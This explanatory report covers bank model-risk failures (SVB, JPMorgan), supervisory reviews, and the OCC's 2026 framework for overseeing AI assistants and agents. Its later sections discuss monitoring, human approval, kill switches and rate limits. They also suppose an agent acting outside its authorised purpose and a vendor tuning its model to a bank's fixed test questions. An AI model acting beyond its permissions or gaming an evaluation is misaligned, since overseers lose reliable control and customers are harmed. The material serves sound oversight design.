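The Federal Reserve (2023) said in announcing the results of its review that supervisors had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities as the bank grew. One of its four main takeaways was that when supervisors did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* called the assessment damning.

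Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, also blamed a shift in supervisory policy that he said had lowered standards and encouraged a less assertive approach. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a commentary on the review, bankregblog called such conclusions the most interesting but also the most nebulous. It is hard to prove that examiners would have acted sooner under a different policy. Barr took office in July 2022, so his explanation placed part of the blame on decisions made before he arrived. The dates of the examinations and the formal finding are firmer evidence.

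### A bad model, weak staff or slow supervision?

In both cases, a measure gave a warning and people with authority over the measure changed it. Barr likewise concluded that SVB had changed the assumptions in its interest-rate models and liquidity stress tests (estimates of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis) to reduce measured risk instead of fully dealing with the risk itself. But each failure also has other explanations.

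Bad models don't fully explain the two failures. JPMorgan's new VaR model was bad, and the old one was not very good either. On 10 April 2012 the derivatives portfolio lost about $400 million in a day, which was six times the new model's VaR in late January and three times the old model's. Even a perfect VaR model might have missed the danger of holding positions so large that the bank could not sell them without moving the market. But a bad model doesn't explain why the bank, after a hurried review, replaced a measure that showed a limit breach with one that did not. At SVB, the earlier assumption produced the more useful result.

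Weak staffing explains the spreadsheet error at JPMorgan better than any theory about motives, since nobody has shown that the developer made it on purpose. The developer lacked experience with VaR, and the CIO had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012. But the reviewers understood the model well enough to see that copying data by hand was dangerous, and they approved the model anyway. A more skilled team might have caught the formula error and still given way on the conditions.

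Slow supervision helps explain how long the problems lasted. The OCC could have questioned the fall in VaR in February 2012, and an order from the Fed in 2021 might have made SVB buy shorter bonds. However, both banks knew about the breaches before their supervisors did, and neither needed permission to reduce its positions.

The evidence of motive is stronger for JPMorgan, because the email about the reviewers was written when the bank was struggling to stay within its risk limit. For SVB, the evidence is mostly the timing and direction of the change and the weak support for it. Its managers may have believed the consultant's study. Even so, a bank should test a convenient result harder than an inconvenient one, and SVB did not.

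### What was missing, and who could have noticed

Of the three conditions for effective challenge, influence was most clearly missing at JPMorgan. The reviewers identified a serious weakness, but their objection did not delay the model or limit its use. Incentives were also poor, because the developer answered to a trader who wanted a lower figure. Competence was uneven, as the missed formula and limited back-testing show.

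Someone outside the CIO could have seen most of this by the end of March 2012. The organisation chart showed whom the developer worked for. The approval document listed the unfinished repairs, and the bank's risk reports contained the sudden fall in VaR and the breaches of other limits. An internal auditor comparing these documents could have seen that something was wrong without understanding credit derivatives.

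SVB's risk department lacked influence too. The chief risk officer gave up the role in April 2022, the month of the change, and the bank did not appoint a successor until around the end of the year. Without a leader, the department was poorly placed to overrule the finance staff on a major assumption. The Federal Reserve also found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk, which gave them a reason to keep the higher-yielding bonds.

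Competence is harder to judge at SVB. A competent reviewer would have asked how the bank could know the life of deposits that had mostly arrived within the past two years. The weakness of the final assumption suggests that either nobody raised the question or it was ignored. The minutes of the committee that approved the change could have shown which. An examiner could have requested them in May 2022, along with the consultant's instructions, to see whether SVB had asked for an open-ended study or for support for a longer deposit life.

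The 2011 guidance set the right expectations and was in force when both banks changed their risk measures, but it did not prevent either failure. In January 2013, after losing billions of dollars on the trades, JPMorgan accepted formal orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It told investors that many of the required fixes matched those its own task force and board had recommended after the losses.

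### Changing a model to remove a breach

A bank can't forbid all changes to a model when a desk is over its limit, because the model may be wrong. If a data fault doubles a desk's VaR, the bank should fix the fault at once, and traders who believe that a model overstates their risk should be able to say so. The bank needs a way to accept honest corrections without letting people use model changes to avoid their limits.

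One way is to rescale the limit whenever the model changes. JPMorgan's new model cut the CIO's VaR by half with no cut in positions, so the $95 million limit should also have fallen by half, to $47.5 million. The CIO's new VaR of $66 million would still have been a breach. This is fair to the traders, because whoever set the original limit was relying on the old model's figures and in effect approved positions of a certain size. If senior managers want to allow larger positions, they can raise the limit and sign the decision. Dimon did this when he approved the temporary increase to $140 million, which was open, recorded and due to expire within days.

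Rescaling works less well for SVB, because one changed assumption can affect different parts of a balance sheet differently. The bank could instead have reported its exposure under both the old and new assumptions about deposit life, and applied the limit to the worse result until it had a year or two of evidence on how the new deposits behaved. It would have lost some income if the longer life had proved correct.

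A bank can also look for a pattern across all its models by comparing the dates of model changes with the dates of limit breaches. Suppose a bank makes 40 changes in a year, ten of them to models that are in breach. Of the other 30, half lower the measured risk and half raise it, as one might expect of ordinary maintenance. Nine of the ten changes made during a breach lower it. If those ten were ordinary maintenance too, the chance that nine or more would lower the measured risk would be only about 1%. There may be an innocent reason, since a model that overstates risk is more likely to be in breach. The auditor would have to read the nine files, starting with any in which the people who asked for the change also ran the positions.

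## How often challenge and monitoring have caught failing models

Nobody outside the banks knows how often effective challenge and ongoing monitoring catch a failing model, because a bank has little reason to disclose a faulty model that its validator finds in time. But a bank that loses billions, as JPMorgan did in 2012, has to explain the loss to investors and investigators.

The public record therefore can't give a success rate. Suppose one group of banks has 100 failing models in a year and catches 95 of them before they cause losses, while another group has five failing models and catches none. Both groups have five public failures, so an outsider can't tell which group's validators caught 95% of the failing models and which caught none.

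### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would start with a complete list of models at many banks, drawn up before conditions changed. Researchers would record how strong each bank's challenge was, which models later failed, when someone first raised a warning, and how the bank responded. They would also count false alarms, because a validator could catch every failure by rejecting every model.

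It is hard to find a comparison group for banks under the 2011 guidance because the Federal Reserve and OCC applied it to all their banks at once. Stress tests and other reforms were being introduced at the same time, so if losses fell after 2011, the cause could be the guidance, another reform, or a better economy. Comparing banks that spend a lot on validation with banks that spend little is also unreliable, since a bank may spend more because its models are riskier.

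Changes that reached some banks before others offer a better comparison. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, six years after the other two agencies, so a researcher could check whether forecast errors then fell at FDIC-supervised banks relative to similar banks. A researcher could also compare banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold in the 2026 guidance, although few US banks are close to that size. Either study would need the banks' own forecasts, which they don't publish model by model.

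The evidence below shows how well challenge and monitoring worked in particular banks. It does not isolate the effect of the 2011 guidance on losses or forecast errors. Some of it is older than the guidance, and some comes from Europe.

### Which firms saw the mortgage losses coming

The best comparison of firms under the same shock is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). In November 2007, after US borrowers with weak credit had begun to default on subprime mortgages, the group's members, from seven supervisory agencies in five countries, asked managers at 11 large banks and securities firms what had worked.

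The firms' main losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many securities and pay investors in a fixed order. Investors in the safest part, the super-senior tranche, are the last to take losses. Suppose a pool holds $100 million and the super-senior tranche is the last $70 million. The first $30 million of losses leaves the tranche untouched, and every further dollar lost falls on it. A record of payments from good years would therefore show no sign of risk, even if the pool's losses had come close to $30 million.

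These tranches had little price history, so some firms used the price history of corporate bonds with the same top credit rating. This built a distribution shift into their models, because the bonds and the tranches behaved differently when mortgages failed. The firms that fared worse kept valuing the tranches at or close to face value, even as the mortgages behind them deteriorated. The Senior Supervisors Group called these firms' approach "mechanical" because the firms accepted their main risk system's estimates without challenging them.

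The firms that fared better had doubted the credit ratings and employed people who could analyse the underlying loans. Some cut back their CDO business because they noticed rising defaults in their own consumer lending. They also tested their valuations, sometimes by selling a small part of a holding to see what a buyer would pay.

At some firms, managers took their concerns to senior executives in the summer of 2006, which gave the firms up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still cheap. By the first half of 2007, senior managers at virtually all the firms were discussing the risks, but it was becoming too late to act on them. Other firms had understood the risks and chosen to accept them, so better monitoring would not have changed their decision.

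In back-tests for the third quarter of 2007, the firms reported between two and 16 value-at-risk (VaR) exceptions, when a correct 99% model should have produced fewer than one. Most firms correctly blamed the jump in market volatility, but this did not help them identify which models to fix. Outdated prices also made the exceptions harder to interpret. If a desk records a security at 100 for 60 days and then cuts it to 80, the data in its VaR model show two calm months followed by one huge loss, although the value may have been falling all along.

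The group's findings are also relevant to how closely reviewers should work with the business. Risk managers' independence was not an issue at the firms it visited, but risk managers at the firms with greater difficulties had less contact with the people running the business.

This is useful evidence, but the supervisors knew which firms had lost money before they asked about practices, and managers at successful firms tend to describe their firms' habits as wise. The sample was also small. Suppose five of the 11 firms did well, and five of the 11 followed some practice that made no difference. There would be about a 7% chance that at least four of the five successful firms had followed it. Supervisors who compared 30 such practices should expect about two to look important.

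The review also covered events only through the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. The Senior Supervisors Group's follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), concentrated on firms that had relied too heavily on uninterrupted access to funding. Such a firm could collapse when its lenders withdrew, even if it had valued its CDOs correctly.

### Goldman Sachs in December 2006

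Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a firm that reacted early. By December 2006, its mortgage business had lost money ten trading days in a row, according to HousingWire's report on the findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation of the crisis. On 13 December, analysts sent a report on the main risks to the chief financial officer, David Viniar, and the chief risk officer, Craig Broderick. Executives began reducing the firm's mortgage exposure the next day.

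The warning came from daily profit and loss figures rather than a formal model test. A VaR back-test counts only large losses, so ten modest losses in a row may produce no exceptions. Such a run doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a desk that is equally likely to gain or lose each day will have one in about one year out of nine. But it is unusual enough to justify a meeting, which costs almost nothing compared with a large mortgage loss.

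Goldman had an advantage because the people who received the report could order the positions cut, and they did so at once. They had what the 2011 guidance would later call "influence". Goldman acted more than four years before the guidance was issued, so the case is evidence for the practice but can't show whether the guidance itself has any effect.

In a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Viniar said that Goldman had cut its exposure so far that it sometimes stood to gain from falling prices. But in 2008 its portfolio tended to be positioned for rising prices, and it lost money on residential mortgage products.

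When a firm spots a problem early and sells the risk, the buyers may take the loss instead. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed among its exhibits a Goldman email from that December with the words "let's be aggressive distributing things", meaning selling them to others. HousingWire quotes a statement that Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, did not believe the firm had behaved improperly. Whether or not the sales were proper, buyers who took on Goldman's mortgage risk also took on its losses, so supervisors who want a safer banking system should not count every early sale as a success.

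### What the ECB found when it checked

Supervisors can learn about quiet failures by inspecting models themselves. The largest such exercise is the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), which began in 2016. It covered models that large euro-area banks use to calculate capital requirements. Banks already needed supervisors' permission to use these models. Inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,800 findings, about 29 per investigation, and rated roughly 30% of them as severe.

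| What inspectors examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| PDs for loans to households and small businesses | 67% |
| Loss given default for the same loans | 95% |
| PDs and loss given default for larger companies and banks | 96% |
| Method for calculating VaR | About 60% |
| Validation and governance of models for losses when a trading partner defaults | 60% |

Loss given default is the share of a loan that the bank fails to recover after a default. It is harder to estimate than the probability of default because the bank can learn only from borrowers who defaulted, and recoveries take years. Large companies and banks seldom default, so data on them are even scarcer.

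The ECB also examined how 55 banks organised their work on credit models. Internal validation accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked suitable tests or thresholds for back-testing, ranking power, stability and overrides. Some banks' validators were not properly independent.

These results show that many faults remained in models that had been approved for use and then validated internally. They don't show what share of faults the banks' own validators had caught. Some findings reflected national differences in how supervisors had interpreted the rules, or a past lack of guidance. A fault in a model's method also doesn't necessarily make its forecasts wrong.

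The ECB could estimate that share by comparing its findings with the banks' own. Suppose a bank's validators found 40 faults in a model, and ECB inspectors later found 30, including 20 that the validators had already found. The validators therefore caught two-thirds of the inspectors' faults. If they caught the same share of all faults, the model has about 60. The two teams found 50 between them, so about ten remain undetected. This method probably overstates the validators' share, because both teams will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, but it would still be a better measure than a count of public disasters.

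The ECB estimated that its restrictions on models, together with the model changes it approved, would raise banks' risk-weighted assets (their assets adjusted for risk) by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic 8% capital requirement, that corresponds to about €22 billion of capital. The ECB (2021) said that banks had held more risk than they previously estimated. That fairly describes the direction of the forecast error, but the 12% doesn't measure its size, because it includes safety margins that supervisors imposed where data were poor and model changes that they approved as part of the investigations.

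The ECB gave banks a year or more to make about three-quarters of the repairs it ordered. In the meantime, it restricted how banks used models that set capital requirements too low.

### US stress tests and the Federal Reserve's own models

In the US, the Federal Reserve assessed banks' models as part of its annual review of the largest banks' capital plans, which began in 2011. The review used estimates of how each bank would fare in a severe recession. The Fed could object to a plan because the estimated capital was too low or because the bank's planning, including its models, was poor. As the National Law Review noted, a bank could meet the capital requirement and still fail the review. An objection could stop a bank from paying dividends, so weak modelling could limit payouts even in a good year.

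However, the Federal Reserve's objections are poor evidence about particular models. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) found that the Federal Reserve had not disclosed enough for outsiders to fully understand its reasons.

GAO also compared the banks' own stress tests from 2013 to 2015 with the Federal Reserve's. On average, the banks projected capital ratios 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the Federal Reserve did. Federal Reserve staff acknowledged that using the banks' results in the assessment might encourage banks to design milder tests. The gap doesn't prove that they did so, because banks could assume in their own scenarios that they would cut dividends, which preserves capital. The recessions in the scenarios never happened, so nobody knows whose estimates were more accurate.

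In December 2014, the Federal Reserve's model validation unit judged the governance of the Fed's stress-test models against the Fed's own 2011 guidance for banks and found fundamental weaknesses in key areas. The unit's report isn't public, but the Fed's inspector general and GAO have described it. The inspector general's own review, *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model Validation Activities* (2015), also called for further improvements. The case gives outsiders a rare view of a successful challenge inside an institution.

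In 2016, GAO found that the Federal Reserve had not measured the uncertainty of its capital estimates for individual banks. The Federal Reserve produced each estimate by combining separate models for loan losses, revenue and other items, which it did review. Suppose three models each typically miss by 0.5 percentage points of a bank's capital ratio. If their errors are unrelated, the combined estimate typically misses by about 0.9 points. If a shared assumption makes them all err in the same direction, it misses by 1.5 points. Whether a bank may pay a dividend depends on the combined estimate, but reviewers who look at one model at a time can't tell how large its error is likely to be.

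The Federal Reserve generally agreed with the recommendations but was slow to carry them out. GAO's *Federal Reserve Recommendations* (2020) reported that, as of March 2020, the Federal Reserve had begun some projects but still had no process for communicating how uncertain its capital estimates were.

### Errors that save capital

Careless mistakes should make risk estimates too high about as often as too low. If the errors mostly save the bank money, incentives are a more likely cause. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) examined this with records of individual loans in Germany, where banks were allowed to use their own risk estimates to set capital requirements. A lower estimated probability of default (PD) reduced the capital a bank had to hold.

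Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the estimates. Under the Basel formula, a bank needs about €74,000 of capital for a typical €1 million business loan if the probability of default is 1%, and about €92,000 if it is 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore holds about a fifth less capital against the loan than it should.

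German banks adopted the model-based approach in stages, so loans made under it could be compared with loans made under the old system. This comparison helps show whether PDs were too low only because of a recession, which could have that effect without any bad intent because banks estimate PDs from past years. *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates but lower capital requirements. Banks also charged higher interest on them. This suggests that the people who set prices recognised a risk that the capital models missed, although higher rates can also make it harder for borrowers to repay.

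Large banks gained most from the change. Behn and colleagues found that these banks' capital requirements fell and that they expanded lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the models. A validator who raised the estimated probabilities of default would therefore have slowed the bank's growth.

Casellina and colleagues found the opposite bias in later European data on business loans, where PDs were too high on average. But those data start after the ECB's review had begun and include years when government relief held defaults down. Stricter supervision may have corrected the earlier bias, or the PDs may look too high only because conditions in those years were good for borrowers. The German results are still a reason to check the direction of a bank's errors as well as their size.

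### Sudden, slow and narrow changes

The record of catching failing models looks different depending on how conditions changed. A sudden, public change, such as the pandemic, tests a bank's response more than its monitoring.

Slow changes give banks the best chance of a useful warning, but a bank must still be willing to act on it. Mortgage quality worsened over many months, and some firms used that time to reduce their exposure. Silicon Valley Bank also had months of warning, but during that time it relied on a more reassuring assumption. The evidence is least certain for credit models, because the ECB found that many banks had weak tests for detecting gradual decline, but its review doesn't show how often this went undetected until it caused losses.

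Changes within one product are the easiest to miss because they barely affect the portfolio average. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans with a PD of 2%, and 200 of them are a new type whose default rate rises to 6%. Total defaults rise from 200 to 208, which is well within chance variation. Among the 200 new loans, however, defaults rise from 4 to 12, an increase of about 4 standard deviations if borrowers default independently. Monitoring each product separately would reveal the problem but would also produce more false alarms.

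Even separate monitoring fails if the model assigns the product no risk. Several firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that their systems assigned zero risk to trades that paired a corporate bond with a contract insuring it, on the assumption that the two prices would keep moving together. Such a position could grow indefinitely and never appear in the risk figures. Several firms found it useful to return to plain limits on the total size of their positions, because those limits don't depend on assumptions that can stop being true.

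## Applying challenge and monitoring to AI systems

Banks now use AI systems that write to customers and act on their accounts, but the main US guidance on model risk does not cover them. The 2026 guidance applies to machine-learning models, such as a fraud model that finds patterns in past payments. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human supervision. The OCC explained in April that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

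The guidance can cover only part of the process behind a decision. Suppose the bank uses a language model, a system that reads and writes text, to read applicants' payslips and pass their income to the personal-loan score. The guidance covers the score but not the language model. If the language model mistakes a monthly income for an annual one, the applicant gets too few points, and a validator who examines only the score will find nothing wrong.

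Banks still have to manage these risks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the agencies expected existing risk management and governance to inform banks' controls on the excluded systems. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) made the same point to bankers in June.

### From a footnote to a framework

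The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which announced the guidance, said the agencies planned to follow up on the exclusion by issuing a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Orrick (2026) reported in mid-May that they still planned to do so, but the request does not appear to have come out by the end of November. In a separate and narrower exercise, the FDIC asked for comments on its examinations of banks' technology, including how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

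By June, examiners had nonetheless begun raising AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking more specific questions, according to another Reuters report, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026): what limits banks place on AI agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The October report cites unnamed sources, and the three agencies declined to comment.

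In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the officials who oversee state-chartered banks, issued a guide to help state examiners assess AI according to its risk. The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and an accompanying framework for its examiners. The OCC took "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for what US law had called artificial intelligence, so the term includes quite ordinary software.

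The OCC's super intelligence framework creates no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Most of the framework's wording describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may still refer to the framework, so banks have a good reason to read it.

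The OCC divides the subject into 16 components, such as data governance, testing and cybersecurity, and groups them under six pillars. The pillars are purpose (what a system may do), risk (what happens if it goes wrong), control (preventing bad actions), oversight (who watches the system and is accountable for it), resilience (containing a failure and recovering from it) and assurance (evidence that the controls work).

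The framework also sorts uses of AI into four tiers. The table follows the summary in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with a large impact that is hard to reverse | Payment agent, instant credit decisions, release of payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
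| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, with reversible results | Summaries of documents for credit memos, research |
| 4: Low | Takes no action and has no access to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools, answers to general staff questions |

The OCC's method uses seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how explainable its output is, and where the system came from. The method does not require a specific formula for combining these factors or assign fixed controls to each tier.

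In November the OCC observed that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Under the April guidance, by contrast, a method has to be complex to count as a model, and many fixed rules fall outside the definition. For systems that act, authority is a better test than complexity, because a bank can lose money through a very simple program if it can send payments.

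### Reviewing a system the bank cannot open

Suppose the bank buys an AI assistant, built on a vendor's language model, that answers 20,000 questions a month from its personal-loan customers. A reviewer can trace a loan score to a table of points, but the assistant's answers come from a vast number of numerical settings that the vendor keeps secret. Even the vendor's engineers may be unable to explain a particular answer.

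The reviewer can still start by asking what the system is for. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks describe a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". For example, if the bank specifies that the assistant must pass every complaint to a person, the reviewer can write 100 complaints in different styles and count how many reach one. A description such as "helps borrowers with their loans" is too vague to test. Mayer Brown suggests putting the same limits in the vendor's contract.

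Sensitivity analysis also applies to language models. The reviewer can reword a question slightly and check that the answer stays the same. However, a language model may also give different answers to exactly the same question, which complicates this test. If the assistant gets a question about late fees wrong one time in 20, a reviewer who asks it once has a 95% chance of missing the error. Asking it 20 times gives a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

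Tests on data from another period are harder to trust when the model is a language model. The reviewer of the loan score could use a defunct lender's records because the developers had never seen them. A language model's developers may have trained it on much of the public internet. If the bank asks the model to judge a company from its 2019 accounts, the training data may include news reports of how the company fared in 2020, which would make the model look like a better forecaster than it is. The reviewer needs to test it on private records or on events from after its training ended.

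The reviewer also has fewer people to question. Someone found the weakness in the loan score by asking the developers why home ownership was worth 30 points. The bank's staff can't answer such questions about a vendor's model, and a vendor with thousands of customers has little reason to spend a week on one bank's questions. The vendor may also depend on another company's model. The National Law Review describes these "nested" arrangements, in which a bank has no contract with the AI provider it relies on but is still accountable if the system harms the bank's customers.

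The agencies are meanwhile proposing looser guidance on all vendors. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies think banks have applied the 2023 version too broadly and treated it as prescriptive. Under the proposal, which was open for comment until 16 November, a bank could accept some remaining risk if it had few alternatives. Banks that want the most capable language models may often rely on this provision, since only a few companies make them.

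### Monitoring when the vendor changes the model

Unlike the loan score, which stayed the same while borrowers changed, the assistant may itself change when the vendor changes the model. Steptoe says the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may not be enough when a system's behaviour can change through model updates, new prompts (the instructions the system receives) or changes by third parties. For example, a validator might approve the assistant in March, but customers might be using a different model in April.

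The bank can detect such changes with a fixed set of questions. Suppose its staff write 400 questions with agreed answers and put them to the assistant every night. The assistant usually gets four wrong, but one night it gets 16 wrong. Two of the earlier mistakes have disappeared, and 14 answers that used to be right are now wrong. If nothing had changed, a split as uneven as 14 to two would occur less than 1% of the time. Because the questions are the same every night, the bank can rule out a change in what customers ask and go straight to the vendor. It also gets the results overnight, whereas testing a credit model can mean waiting a year to see which borrowers default.

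If the vendor gets hold of the questions in the set, it can tune the model to answer them, and the bank will then learn little from the results about how the model answers other questions. The questions will also go out of date as the bank changes its products. The bank could replace 20 questions a month and keep the rest, so that it can still compare one month with the next.

The bank also has to look at real conversations, because a fixed set of questions can't show how the assistant handles those that nobody thought to include. It can label the conversations by topic and apply the stability index to the topics, much as it does to score bands. The index will rise if customers suddenly ask far more about missed payments, but it doesn't measure whether the answers have become worse. A rise in complaints or in requests to speak to a person would be a better clue, although customers who believe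 a wrong answer won't complain about it.

People also have to decide what counts as an error. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an AI system's vague answer about early repayment is misleading. If each follows their own standard, the recorded error rate can change because a different person was on duty. The bank can reduce this problem by writing down its rules before the review starts and giving some replies to two reviewers without telling them that someone else is reviewing the same reply.

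### When an agent acts before anyone looks

When a loan officer overrides a model, there is a clear record because the officer's decision differs from the recommendation based on the model's score. If an AI agent acts before a person makes a decision, there may be no recommendation to override.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains two forms of human oversight in the framework. A human in the loop reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system while it acts by itself, and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

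Suppose the assistant can now also move customers' payment dates and makes 2,000 such changes a month. If an employee has to approve each one, every rejection is an override, and the bank can record the reason as before. But the bank also has to check that the employee is paying attention. Suppose a careful review of a random sample shows that 1.5% of the proposed changes are wrong, or about 30 a month. If the employee rejects only two a month, they are catching at most one wrong change in 15. Without the separate review, the low override rate would have suggested that the assistant was working well.

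Crowell & Moring quotes the OCC as calling this kind of approval "a nominal click". According to the National Law Review, a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity, and authority to reject or halt an action, and high volumes can undermine the review. This list is close to the 2011 conditions for effective challenge, but it adds enough time and omits incentives. Even with the other conditions met, a reviewer whose manager counts approvals per hour has a reason to approve actions without examining them.

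If nobody approves the agent's changes in advance, the bank can still record each change it reverses, each time someone stops the agent, and the reason. Reversals work as late overrides, and a rise in them is a useful warning. But they include only mistakes that someone noticed, and tracking them is less useful for payments to other banks, which may be impossible to recover.

Speed matters more here than in lending. Suppose a fault makes the agent move payment dates at random, and the employee on duty notices after three hours. By then, an agent that can make 1,000 changes an hour will have affected 3,000 customers, while one that the bank limits to 50 an hour will have affected 150. The National Law Review lists such rate limits among the controls in the framework, along with circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when a measure passes a set level, and kill switches, which let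 a person stop it. These controls, like simple limits on the size of trading positions, work even if everyone has misjudged the system.

The bank should also log everything the agent does and compare it with what the agent is allowed to do. The OCC suggests that action outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result seems reasonable. This standard is stricter than judging results and easier to enforce. If the bank never authorised the agent to waive fees, a computer can find every waiver in the log without anyone having to decide whether the customer deserved it.

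Some supervisors doubt that human approval deserves so much weight. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. They are right that a tired employee with a long queue offers little protection. But naming an accountable executive does not stop a wrong payment either, so a bank also needs automatic limits on its riskiest agents.

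### What a sample of 300 can detect

Banks can't read every reply that a busy assistant writes, so people usually check a sample. Suppose an assistant writes 20,000 replies a month, of which 0.5%, or 100, are normally wrong. After the vendor makes a change, the error rate rises to 1.5%, or 300 replies. Staff check 300 randomly chosen replies each month and raise an alarm if they find at least four errors.

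The sample contains an average of 1.5 errors in a normal month and 4.5 after the change. If the reviewers recognise every error, they have about a 66% chance of raising the alarm in the first month after the change. If they recognise only half, they find 2.25 errors on average and the chance falls to about 19%.

| Sample and reviewers | Monthly chance of a false alarm at 0.5% | Monthly chance of an alarm at 1.5% | Average wait for an alarm after the change |
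|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies, every error recognised | 6.5% | 66% | 1.5 months |
| 300 replies, half of errors recognised | 0.7% | 19% | 5.3 months |
| 600 replies, half of errors recognised | 6.5% | 66% | 1.5 months |
| 300 replies, old errors recognised but new kind always missed | 6.5% | 6.5% | 15 months |

The change adds 200 wrong replies a month. About 300 extra customers get a wrong answer before the alarm goes off if the reviewers are good, and about 1,050 do if the reviewers miss half the errors.

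The last two rows show why it matters which errors the reviewers miss. If they miss errors at random, because they are tired or in a hurry, the bank can compensate by doubling the sample. It can also keep the sample at 300 and lower the trigger to three errors, which gives a 39% chance of an alarm after the change and a 4% chance of a false one. But if the vendor's change introduces a new kind of error that the reviewers don't recognise, a larger sample doesn't help. They will find errors at the same rate as before the change, so any alarm will be due to chance.

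A bank can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the replies. If reviewers find 20 of 40, they probably recognise between a third and two-thirds of errors like those. The bank can then adjust its trigger or train its reviewers. However, the test covers only mistakes the bank can think to plant, so it gives little evidence of how well reviewers would catch new kinds.

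Random samples also tend to miss rare, serious errors. If one reply in 10,000 reveals another customer's details, this happens about twice a month, but a sample of 300 replies has only a 3% chance of including a case. Even if the sample contains no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 1%. The framework mentions monitoring for infrequent events that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance. For such events, the bank would do better to restrict the data the assistant can reach and automatically search all its replies for account numbers.

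### When the system is better than its reviewers

The sampling example assumes that reviewers are right when they flag an error. That may not hold when an AI system is better at the task than they are.

Suppose the language model that reads payslips also decides whether an applicant's documents prove their income. It is right 99% of the time, while the employee who checks its work is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18 of 300 cases, and the model will be right in about 15 of those. If the bank treats the employee's view as correct, it will record an error rate of 6% instead of 1% and may withdraw a good system. If the bank lets the employee overrule the model whenever they disagree, its final decisions will be right 95% of the time, the same as the employee's.

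Effective challenge has never required a reviewer to outperform the model. No validator can predict defaults better than a good loan score just by reading application forms, but the validator can check the score against whether borrowers later repay or default. The competence condition is therefore hardest to meet when there is no later outcome to check, as with a reply about loan terms or a summary of a contract. The reviewer's judgment is then the only standard for the output, and a reviewer who knows less than the system can't set that standard.

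The bank can get better answers by giving reviewers an easier task than the system had. In the example, it could send the 18 disagreements to a second person who has the original documents, half an hour for each case, and the ability to phone the employer. This would take nine hours a month. Checking a quoted fee against the fee schedule is also much easier than writing the whole reply, so the bank could require the assistant to show the source of every figure.

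These methods still miss cases where the employee and the model make the same mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, a sample of 300 will contain hardly any such cases. But a good forgery may fool both. Checking a few random cases where the two agree would help, if the checks include calls to employers.

### Using AI to review AI

Usually a person checks an AI system's work. The OCC prepared its framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text. A bank can also use one AI system to check another. The National Law Review lists "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large language model grades another system's output, among the forms of testing in the framework.

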